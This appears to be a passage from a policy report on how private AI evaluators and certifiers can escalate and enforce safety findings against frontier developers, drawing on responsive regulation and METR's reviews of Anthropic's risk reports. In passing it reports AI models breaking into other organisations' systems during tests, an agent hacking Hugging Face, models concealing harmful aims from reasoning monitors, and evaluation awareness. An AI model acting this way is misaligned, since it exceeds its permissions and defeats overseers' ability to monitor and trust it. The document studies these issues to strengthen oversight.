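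Most private overseers have no severe sanction to threaten. Some might be tempted to bluff, like the British water pollution inspectors Keith Hawkins studied. The fines available to those inspectors were tiny, so they played up the humiliation of appearing in court. Braithwaite left open how far a regulator can get by bluffing. An AI overseer probably can't get very far, because the developer negotiated the contract and knows exactly what the overseer may do.

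### Third parties and stronger allies

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture was tripartism, which gives an outside group a formal role in enforcement. The group sees the same information as the regulator, joins its negotiations with the company, and can take legal action if the regulator will not. In a factory, for example, an elected union representative could accompany the safety inspector, receive the report, and pursue a violation that the inspector had let pass. On his website, Braithwaite still presents tripartism as what responsive regulation is about, arguing that a regulator that deals only with business will be open to capture and corruption by money.

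Critics of the idea, according to *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008), worry that these groups would become shadow regulators, that people would dispute whom they represent, and that decisions would stall. *Responsive regulation in practice* (Van der Heijden, 2020), a review of the academic literature, notes that third parties spot visible, low-risk violations more easily than hidden, high-risk ones, and so can swamp a regulator with trivial cases. In AI, anyone can post a screenshot of an offensive chatbot reply, but very few people can tell whether a company's monitoring of its internal agents works.

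A private AI evaluator could be the third party in a public scheme, much like the union representative. If no regulator is involved, the evaluator takes the regulator's place, and a third party should watch it. This could be a small independent panel that sees every adverse finding and can ask for an explanation when the evaluator takes no action.

That still leaves the overseer short of power. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, Braithwaite (2005) examined a similar problem in poor countries whose regulators cannot stand up to large companies. Building on an idea of Peter Drahos's, he proposed networked escalation, in which a weak regulator brings in allies instead of imposing heavier penalties of its own. The regulator first relies on the company to regulate itself. If that fails, it enlists a couple of partners, such as a professional body or an international organisation,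 and then more if those are not enough.

The regulator in this scheme need not be a state. In one of Braithwaite's examples, a local human rights group first shames an offender alone, then with Human Rights Watch and the US embassy, and later also with Amnesty International, UN agencies and investigative journalists. A private AI overseer is in much the same position, and its potential allies include other evaluators, insurers, large customers, investors and public authorities.

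Braithwaite also drew a network in which only two members had enough connections to escalate in this way. An overseer therefore needs to make its arrangements before anything goes wrong. An insurer that has agreed to review a developer's cover within two weeks of an adverse finding is much more useful than one with no prior contact with the overseer. Companies can call on allies too, as Braithwaite acknowledges, and can escalate to litigation or political pressure. The largest AI developers are far better placed to do this than any evaluator.

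### What happened when regulators tried it

Van der Heijden's review is the broadest test of the theory so far. He began with 1,012 journal articles and found 30 that reported direct observations of how responsive regulation performed. These covered 24 separate cases, 19 of which used some form of tit for tat.

| Result compared with other approaches | Cases |
|---|---|
| Better | 8 |
| Worse | 6 |
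| Dependent on circumstances, or no different | 10 |

Some of the successes were large, with Florida's tax authority collecting more revenue and Chinese firms saving more energy. But half of the studies that reported better results did not quantify the improvement. The cases also varied too widely for eight against six to count as a narrow win, and Van der Heijden concluded that "it depends".

Van der Heijden also found that responsive regulation seems to work better when the two sides meet repeatedly, the company is thinking about the long term, and the industry knows that the regulator will follow through. Scholz's model would predict the importance of repeated contact. Companies tend to think regulators are harsher than they mean to be, and some experience a step up the pyramid as bullying, so a regulator should explain the steps at the outset. Inspectors may also pursue easy cases and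 avoid hard ones. In Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, a shorter account of the review, van der Heijden adds that a scheme that never changes may lose its effect as companies learn to "roll with the punches".

One of the successful cases reversed the order of the pyramid. When China's Jiangsu province introduced new energy efficiency rules, local officials began with formal, coercive enforcement and relaxed it once they knew which firms were willing to comply. The strict start showed everyone what the rules required and that they would be enforced. This approach may be useful to AI overseers, since developers and evaluators have had little time to agree on what meeting a standard involves.

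A more basic doubt is whether regulators do what the theory describes. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how businesses perceived an agency's reactions at each stage of an investigation. They found little tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. A more restorative approach, built on dialogue and repairing harm, improved attitudes but not behaviour. An overseer presumably wants the developer to fix the model now and to be candid about the next one, so it has reason to combine a civil tone with firm deadlines, though these effects are too modest to promise much.

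In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) points out that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to put into practice. He suggests that the pyramid became popular partly because it gave inspectors a theoretical justification for the professional freedom they already wanted. He also complains that it crowded out the political questions in Ayres and Braithwaite's book. Braithwaite offers a partial defence on his website, where he treats listening to those affected as more fundamental than the pyramid. The complaint still applies to AI, because a well-designed set of penalties does not settle who should write the standard, and developers have mostly written their own.

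### Objections about fairness, mixed messages and competence

Baldwin and Black collected many further objections, including one from the legal scholar Karen Yeung that the pyramid ties the response to a company's cooperation rather than to the seriousness of what it did. A company that cooperates gets a conversation even if it has caused widespread harm, while an uncooperative one is penalized for a small mistake. This would be hard to defend in AI, where a cooperative developer might have a safeguard that fails to stop requests for help with a biological weapon. One solution is for the overseer to choose the starting step based on the danger, then move up or down based on the developer's cooperation.

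They also point out that the theory works best with a single regulator that sends clear messages. When several bodies share the work, a company may not know who is demanding what. A frontier developer might deal with two non-profit evaluators, a certifier and a government institute at once, and could quote whichever gave the most favourable finding. Networked escalation could make this worse, so the allies should agree on one list of repairs and on who decides when the developer has made them.

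Another objection is that some companies won't respond to tit for tat, so working up from the bottom of the pyramid wastes time. Braithwaite has accepted part of this. In his 2005 version of the pyramid, talking is for those willing to do the right thing, penalties are for those who calculate, and incapacitation, or taking away the ability to do harm, is for those who are irrational or incompetent. His example is the manager of a nuclear plant who lacks the engineering knowledge to run it safely. Neither talking nor fines will help, so the manager has to be removed or the company has to lose its licence.

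Even competent AI developers can face this problem, because they don't always know how to make a model safe. If nobody knows how to build a filter that reliably withstands attack, a higher penalty for failure won't produce one. The developer can only use the model less, restrict who has access to it, or not release it.

### When the first offence cannot be undone

Tit for tat allows the company to cheat once before anything happens to it. In Scholz's example, the agency loses a year of cleaner air, which is bad but bearable, and it can do better the next year. Suppose instead that a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and the model gives real help to people building biological weapons. Others will have copied the weights within hours, and no later penalty can get those copies back.

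Baldwin and Black argue that for potentially catastrophic risks a regulator may have to go straight to the upper steps of the pyramid. Braithwaite would normally try dialogue first, even when the operator of a nuclear plant flouts safety rules and puts thousands of lives at risk. But he allows exceptions for compelling reasons, and the prospect of irreversible harm within days is surely one. In support of his approach, Baldwin and Black cite the argument that companies see enforcement as fair when regulators use persuasion, which makes them more willing to comply voluntarily.

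The two positions are easier to reconcile if the overseer separates protection from punishment. It can ask a developer to hold a release while they talk, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the developer has lost a few days. Even a short delay matters in this industry, so the overseer should reserve such requests for risks of irreversible harm.

Tit for tat's other weak point is its reliance on repeated play. A developer that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may care little about how an overseer will treat the one after that. Its w is then close to zero, even if it is certain to face the same overseer again. Tit for tat cannot deter such a developer, so the overseer needs someone who can stop the release.

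### An example pyramid for a private AI overseer

The pyramid below starts from its base. The deadlines are illustrative, and the overseer and developer would write them into the contract before testing.

| Step | What the overseer does | Trigger | Deadline | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private notice | Sends its evidence to the developer's head of safety | Any adverse finding | 7 days to accept or dispute the finding | Nobody |
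| 2. Repair and retest | Agrees a repair plan and repeats the test | The developer accepts the finding, or a second evaluator upholds it | 30 days to pass the retest | The developer, by giving access; a second evaluator if there is a dispute |
| 3. Warning to the board | Tells the directors what will happen next, and when | No reply, no plan or a failed retest | 7 days to repair the fault or restrict the model | Nobody, if the contract lets the overseer contact the board |
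| 4. Publication | Publishes the finding with the developer's response | The board's deadline passes | 7 days to correct factual errors before publication, then 14 days to repair the fault | Nobody, if the contract allows publication |
| 5. Suspension | Suspends its certificate or, if it issues none, publicly refuses to endorse the safety case | The fault remains 14 days after publication | 30 days, then withdrawal | The certifier, if it is a separate body |
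| 6. Call on allies | Asks insurers, large customers and other evaluators to act as they agreed | The suspension ends without a repair | 14 days | The allies |
| 7. Referral | Passes its evidence to a public authority | The allies' deadline passes, or the overseer suspects a breach of the law at any stage | Set by the authority | The authority |

An overseer with a good contract can carry out steps 1, 3 and 4 alone, and usually step 5. Step 2 depends on the developer, and steps 6 and 7 depend on outsiders, so an overseer without allies can go no further than suspension. If the contract also rules out publication, the remaining pyramid is much like a voluntary code with no upper steps. Referral is at the top because a public authority may be the only body able to compel the developer, though what it can do depends on its legal powers.

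The overseer's first step should depend on the kind of failure. For most failures, including an honest failure to run a promised test, it should start with a private notice. If the failure is a dangerous capability that the developer has already contained, the notice is enough. If a safety argument is unsupported, the overseer need not publish that finding while the developer gathers better evidence. The overseer should report deliberate concealment straight to the board, and also to a public authority if it may be illegal.

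Escalation can take 7 + 30 + 7 + 7 + 14 + 30 + 14 = 109 days if the developer uses all the time allowed. That is reasonable for a flaw in a company's paperwork, but far too long for a model that could help with a biological attack and is about to be released. The scheme therefore needs an emergency route. If the overseer has credible evidence of serious, irreversible harm, it asks the developer within 24 hours to hold the release or restrict the model, and tells the board at the same time. If the developer has not agreed within another 24 hours, the overseer refers the matter to a public authority. The overseer leaves details that would help an attacker out of any public statement. It cannot impose a hold itself, so a hold still depends on the developer or the authority.

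The overseer also needs rules for de-escalating. Once the developer passes the retest, the overseer should lift the suspension and report the repair as prominently as it reported the failure. If a new, unrelated fault appears later, the overseer should start again with private notice. If the same fault comes back, it could go straight to the board. Braithwaite describes inspectors who waive a penalty the first time but get the manager to agree on what will follow if the problem returns, so that the later penalty seems fair.

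The overseer also has to decide how much discretion to keep over deadlines. Fixed deadlines make escalation more likely, but they can also force a public fight over a repair that is two days late. A workable compromise would let the overseer extend each deadline once if it gives the independent panel its reasons in writing. The developer would then know roughly how much extra time it might get.

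## Publishing an adverse finding

Publication is usually the harshest penalty an evaluator can impose by itself if it issues no certificate. The best-documented examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In those reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. METR checks the argument and publishes its verdict, along with an account of what changed between the first and last drafts.

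### From draft to follow-up

The evaluator first sends the developer a draft so that the developer can correct mistakes and supply missing evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) labels some criticisms "Issue resolved by private correspondence". The label marks objections that Anthropic answered privately but not in its own report, so readers know that evidence they can't see changed METR's mind.

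A developer can also respond by revising its document, which leaves the evaluator's criticisms directed at an outdated version. In early 2026, METR addressed this by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version. METR recommends the first review to readers. The second has an appendix listing the criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see which faults the company fixed.

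When METR reviews a redacted report, it asks how much the developer removed, whether the stated reason is accurate, whether secrecy is worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing material bears on any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic made five redactions in the report that METR reviewed in March 2026 and justified four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. The correction was small, but if nobody checked the stated reasons, a developer could also remove an embarrassing fact by calling it a security risk.

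The evaluator then has to tell readers what the redactions removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this at the top of the assessment and listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

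After publication, the evaluator should report what the developer did about the finding. METR promised a further review if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that affected METR's opinions, but this covers changes to the document, not the developer's conduct. An evaluator could also return to each recommendation after, say, 90 days and report whether the developer had adopted it, rejected it or provided no evidence either way.

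### METR's reviews, October 2025 to November 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act against people's wishes in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that the model might pursue a harmful aim without mentioning it in the written reasoning that monitors check for bad intentions, especially if training had penalised it for revealing such thoughts.

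Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Both models were already on sale, so the review came too late to affect their release. Apollo Research had seen an early version of Opus 4 before launch and advised against releasing that version.

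The March 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two large reservations. The model may recognise a test and behave better because of it (evaluation awareness), and Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic revised its report before METR published. The release was again unaffected. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and an evaluator working before launch would not have had that evidence.

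By May, METR had looked more closely at the survey, this time to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed it could, but five had initially said that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, and one never answered directly. METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

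Another fault of the survey was that its lowest probability option was "<50%", so even if every respondent had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with any probability below 50%. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It still accepted that conclusion because its own tests and months of public use supported it. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

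METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. The review came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6, which had been out for months, and it did not apply to Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview. It was a mild penalty because METR had supplied the evidence that Anthropic's report lacked. A reader who wanted only the conclusion would still have read that the risk was very low.

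In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the new rating as a best guess. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

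This verdict was harsher than the earlier ones, but it appeared in October and concerned models that Anthropic had by July. The review is not known to have delayed any release, and no clear change by Anthropic can be credited to it.

METR followed it in November with a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up in its research was "not yet" a factor of two, but in the private version of its report it called a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public would not have learned how close the judgment was if no outsider had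 read the private version.

### Better documents and safer conduct

METR counted the criticisms that fell away as Anthropic revised its first three reports.

| Review | Significant criticisms | Minor criticisms | Time the model had been public |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fell from 6 to 3 | Fell from 17 to 9 | About five months, for Opus 4 |
| March 2026 | 2 removed | 6 removed | Weeks |
| May 2026 | 1 removed | 1 removed | Months |

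The October 2025 figures are net, since the final review also included some new criticisms. In May, METR removed the two criticisms because it expected Anthropic to make the revisions.

These edits came before publication, when Anthropic could still improve how it would look, and they cost little to make. Suppose, hypothetically, that an embarrassing paragraph would cost a developer $1 million in goodwill, while postponing a launch would cost $40 million. The developer would pay someone to spend a day correcting the paragraph, but it wouldn't postpone the launch. The threat of publication can therefore produce a much better report without delaying the release.

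Better reports are useful because other people rely on them, but the more important test is whether Anthropic acted on the recommendations that would have changed its conduct. In March, METR urged the company to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100% coverage, to have people try to defeat its monitoring and review systems, and to do more research into evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring and lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. METR's reviews may have contributed to this work, although Anthropic had its own reasons to do it. Evaluation awareness was already a significant issue in the October 2025 review and remained unresolved after a year of reviews.

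The clearest change in conduct came from gathering evidence for METR, before METR had published anything about it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the scan had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It notified everyone affected.

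The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, before anyone knew about this break-in, METR had taken some comfort from the model's record in public use. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the incident is weak evidence of how customers' copies behaved, but it does show how much can go unnoticed in a record that looks clean.

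### Anthropic's proposal and METR's actual terms

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would require developers of advanced models to regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and publish a review. The review would cover the quality of the evidence and reasoning, any disagreement with the main claims, and whether the redactions were appropriate and important. The California Assembly's privacy committee quoted the proposal in its analysis of SB 813.

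Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, such as trade secrets, national security matters and the design, cost or size of a model. Otherwise they should "generally not be restricted" in what they publish, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. The confidentiality exception could be very large in practice. For example, readers may need details of design and cost to judge how fast a company is improving its models.

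The proposal was also more generous than the terms Anthropic was giving METR at the time. Anthropic kept a general right to veto publication of the March, May and October reviews. It never used this right, but METR accepted the company's main conclusion about risk every time, so nobody yet knows what Anthropic would have done with a review that rejected that conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement in October, under which a METR team would have access much like an employee's. The journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) quoted its publication terms, which give Anthropic no veto and let it demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the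 November assessment, but METR had begun that work in August, before the new arrangement was announced.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has also disclosed that its staff have social ties to AI companies and work in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' employees. An accountant with ties this close to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

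The objection about authority is correct, and the right to publish doesn't resolve it. The reviews are some evidence that METR is not too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it, since its criticisms have been specific and, by October, severe. But the reviews can't show whether a more distant evaluator would have rejected one of Anthropic's conclusions.

### Press releases and restaurant grades

Much stronger evidence that publicity can change behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had received large fines, generally above about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, compares what happened near workplaces fined slightly more than the cutoff with what happened near those fined slightly less. The two groups were much alike, except that OSHA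 usually publicised only the larger fines, so any later difference between the surrounding areas was probably due to the publicity.

An OSHA press release naming a violator led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. This is encouraging for an overseer with few staff, because the benefit came largely from companies that OSHA had not named.

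Published grades have a more mixed record. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose and that diners' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. They also compared the county with the rest of California and found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

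In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the finding that restaurant grades reduced illness, and it did not hold up. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The grades seem to have improved inspection scores, but there is no good evidence that they made diners healthier. Publishing AI evaluations could likewise lead developers to write better risk reports without reducing the risk.

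In both cases the audience could act on the information. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers cleaned up to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who faced the hazards and could complain, bargain or leave. The diners saw a single letter on the door and could eat somewhere else. METR's reviews contain many pages of qualified judgments about one company, so a business can't easily use them to compare Claude with a rival.

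OSHA also chose which workplaces to inspect, whereas Anthropic volunteered. If evaluators publish detailed criticism only of companies that cooperate, developers may learn to keep evaluators out. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publicising refusals as well as findings.

To make its findings easier to use, an overseer should use the first page to identify the failure, the product affected, the repair needed and the date of the next check. The May review could have opened with, "Anthropic's survey does not show that the risk is very low, although METR's own tests suggest that it is." That is short enough for a journalist to quote without losing the criticism.

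### Who would punish a frontier developer?

Customers have less reason to react to an adverse finding about a model than diners do to one about a restaurant. A catastrophe caused by a model would harm the public at large, and a customer who uses the model to write code gets the same product even if METR rejects the safety argument. Customers have more reason to react to a finding that the model leaks data or breaks into computer systems, because they could be liable for the damage.

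Staff are a more promising audience. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom can follow a technical review and could find another job quickly. A published finding also helps employees who have been making the same point internally. Johnson's result may not apply here, though, because the workers in his study were protecting their own health. It is not publicly known whether METR's reviews influenced Anthropic's staff.

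Investors may come to matter more. Anthropic filed to go public in late October 2026, days after METR's critical review appeared. Shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about important risks, and a published review would make it harder for the company to claim that nobody had warned it. Insurers that cover a developer's liability have a similar interest, but their terms are usually private, so outsiders may not see them react.

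Legislators showed more visible interest in 2026. The Assembly committee noted growing support for independent evaluation and said that past audits of AI systems had often followed investigative journalism or public outcry. Public criticism also embarrassed Anthropic over a letter to Congress about its models' break-ins. The letter had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and the company later backed away from it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Amodei also defended its wider record and listed costly decisions it had made for safety. The criticism usefully changed what Anthropic told legislators, but again the change was to a document.

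The strongest reaction in 2026 came after one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported both the slowdown and a delayed model release. The attack had a victim and was easy to understand. METR's reviews mostly concern things that have not happened, so they will probably have less effect unless someone with power over the developer has already agreed to act on them.

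### Lawsuits, secrets and dangerous details

A developer can sue an evaluator for defamation over a false statement that damages the developer's reputation. Such a suit can take years to resolve. Consumers Union, an American product tester, wrote in its magazine in 1970 that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker tended to "wander about the room". Bose sued, arguing that the sound moved only along the wall, and won at trial. An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union in 1984.

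The Court's decision gives American evaluators considerable protection. A company that counts as a public figure must show that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. English law is less favourable to evaluators. A business must first show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss, but the evaluator then generally has to prove that the statement was true or rely on another defence, such as public interest.

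Even a weak lawsuit over a published finding could exhaust a small non-profit's resources. The usual precautions are to keep the test records, let the developer correct factual errors, state the evidence behind each opinion, and buy insurance against legal costs. Careful wording also helps, since "Our testers bypassed the filter in 14 of 20 attempts" is much easier to defend than "the company is reckless". Some places, including California, let defendants ask a court to dismiss a suit early if it targets speech on a public issue.

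Breach of confidentiality is often the greater legal risk, because truth is no defence to breaking a contract. An evaluator that publishes accurate but confidential findings can still owe damages and lose its access, so its main protection is the contract it negotiated before testing.

Some details, such as how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon, should stay secret even if the contract allows publication. Software security researchers have long faced this problem, and many give the maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. An AI evaluator can also allow time for repairs and then publish in two parts, with the failure and its severity in the public report and the method in an annex for the developer and suitable authorities.

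A disclosure deadline works less well when nobody knows how to fix the flaw or when the model's weights are already public. Waiting would leave users uninformed without making them safer. The evaluator should promptly warn users that the safeguard can be bypassed, but share the method only with those who need it.

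## Suspending or withdrawing a certificate

A certifier can take back a statement that other people rely on, which an ordinary evaluator cannot do. Suspension is temporary, while withdrawal ends the certificate. The damage to the holder depends on who was relying on the certificate. Some contracts, insurance policies and public subsidies require one.

### From non-conformity to withdrawal

Certifiers of management systems generally follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for auditing clients and responding when they fall short. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems.

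The procedure starts when an auditor records a non-conformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. A missing training record would usually be minor. A major non-conformity casts doubt on whether the system works at all, as when a developer's policy requires a safety review before every release but the developer has not held one for a year. The client must find the cause and correct the fault by the certifier's deadline.

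If the client does not correct a serious fault, the certifier suspends the certificate. Eurocert Asia's *Policy for Suspending, Withdrawing or Reducing the Scope of Certification* reserves this for clients that have "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the standard. ALS's *Suspension or Withdrawal or Scope Reduction* applies it to clients that are unable or unwilling to conform, so a company can lose its certificate even if it is trying to comply.

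A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. According to BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification*, the certifier restores it once the client has fixed the problem. If the client misses the deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope so that it covers only the sites or products that still comply. An AI certifier could similarly exclude one new model from a certificate's scope without penalizing the developer's other products.

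The usual limit on a suspension is six months. Ghana Standards Authority's *Suspension Withdrawal Reduction of Scope* (2018) gives the client 30 days to report what it has done, provides for posting the client's status on a public website, and allows longer suspensions for specific reasons. This pace is reasonable for a factory, but an AI developer could release several models in six months.

The client can appeal. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier runs the appeal process, but the people who carried out the audit or made the decision may not decide the appeal. The certifier must also retain authority over suspending and withdrawing its certificates, and DTI's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), which accreditors use to examine certifiers, includes a check for this. A certifier that gave a developer a veto would fail that check, but nothing similar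 stops an evaluator from signing away its right to publish.

### How often certifiers withdraw certificates

The decertification rate is the share of holders that lose the certificate for non-compliance in a given period. It should leave out holders that close down, move to another certifier or let their certificates lapse, but published records often make these cases hard to distinguish from withdrawals for non-compliance.

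An American college that loses its accreditation also loses access to federal student aid, which would force many to close. Sanctions against these colleges are unusually well documented. GAO's *Higher Education Accreditation*, a study by the US Congress's audit office, counted those that private accreditors imposed over four and a half years.

American hospitals can likewise qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, through private accreditation. The Joint Commission accredits most hospitals that use this route, and DNV, a Norwegian-owned firm, is a smaller rival. The *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives figures for both.

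The best-known statistics on ISO management standards, from ISO's annual survey, count valid certificates, so a fall in the total could come from withdrawals, lapses or bankruptcies. Some figures are available on penalties imposed by the accreditors that check the certifiers. UKAS's *Sanctions* (2026) lists those that Britain's national accreditor imposed on laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers, but it doesn't give the total number of organisations UKAS accredits.

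| Scheme | Period | Holders | Lost for cause | Voluntary exits | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US colleges, all accreditors | October 2009 to March 2014 | 8,187 | 66 (0.8%, or about 0.2% a year) | Not counted | Weak finances |
| US hospitals, Joint Commission | Fiscal year 2021 | 2,922 | At most 4 (0.1%) | 59 (2.0%) | Serious deficiencies |
| US hospitals, DNV | Fiscal year 2021 | 392 | At most 13 (3.3%) | 5 (1.3%) | Serious deficiencies |
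| Bodies accredited by UKAS | July to September 2026 | Not given | 2 withdrawn, 5 suspended | Not in these figures | Not given |
| Mackerel fisheries in the north-east Atlantic | March 2019 | All certified fisheries | All suspended | None | Overfishing |

The hospital figures are upper limits because they count denials, which include first-time applicants that never held accreditation. DNV's rate may be higher only because it had proportionally more first-time applicants, with 42 initial inspections for its 392 hospitals against the Joint Commission's 35 for 2,922. The pandemic also disrupted inspections that year. CMS adds that accreditors had sometimes classed serious deficiencies as lesser ones, which could produce a "false low" in denials.

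Certifiers in the Marine Stewardship Council's scheme, whose blue label appears on seafood, suspended the mackerel fisheries together because the stock appeared to have declined and the countries fishing it could not agree to keep their combined catch within scientific advice. No single fleet could have fixed this. A similar case could arise in AI if someone found an attack that broke every developer's safeguards. A certifier would then have to suspend all its clients or admit that its certificate no longer meant much.

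Voluntary exits can conceal failures. In late 2018 a complaints panel of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a certification scheme, found labour abuses at a subsidiary of the Indonesian food company Indofood and ordered it to correct them. The subsidiary left the scheme about two months later. This could appear as a voluntary exit in a table like the one above. A scheme should therefore report how many holders left while an investigation or a deadline was still open.

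### Why a low rate is ambiguous

Suppose a scheme has 1,000 certificate holders and withdraws ten certificates in a year, a decertification rate of 1%. If only ten holders were breaking the rules, the certifier has removed every violator. If 100 were, 90 of them still display the certificate.

Independent checks on a random sample can distinguish these two cases. Suppose inspectors visit 50 of the remaining 990 holders and never miss a violation. They will find nothing in the first case, but in the second they should find four or five violators (50 × 90 ÷ 990 ≈ 4.5), with a less than 1% chance of finding none. The back-checks in the Gujarat experiment worked this way.

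In a similar check by CMS in fiscal year 2019, state inspectors revisited 88 hospitals within 60 days of a Joint Commission inspection, without knowing what it had found. They found serious deficiencies at 43 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed at least one serious deficiency at 37 of these. CMS warns against treating this as a simple score, since a hospital counts as a miss even if the accreditor found some of its serious deficiencies. Even so, the Joint Commission's low denial rate is clearly not good evidence that nearly all its hospitals were complying.

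In 2014, the Joint Commission withdrew accreditation from just 1% of hospitals that were out of compliance with Medicare's rules, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient safety issues rarely spur Joint Commission to withdraw seal of approval*. More than 30 hospitals kept their accreditation despite violations that the government considered likely to cause serious injury or death. Mark Chassin, the commission's chief executive, told the newspaper that the commission aimed to prevent problems rather than to punish hospitals.

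Chassin's defence is reasonable if the hospitals fixed the problems, so a scheme also needs to publish how many serious faults it found, how many the holders corrected, how long that took, and how often the same fault came back. The college figures are less complete, but they show that accreditors used the middle steps of the enforcement pyramid and that withdrawal usually followed a warning. Of the 66 colleges that lost accreditation, 45 had received at least one other sanction since October 2009, and accreditors put 328 colleges on probation.

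Whether a scheme punishes the right holders also matters. GAO compared the colleges with the weakest student outcomes, such as high dropout and loan default rates, with those that had the strongest. Overall, the weak colleges were no more likely than the strong ones to face termination or probation from their accreditors. Regional accreditors, which mostly oversee public and non-profit colleges, did sanction weaker colleges more often, but national accreditors, which mostly oversee for-profit ones, did not.

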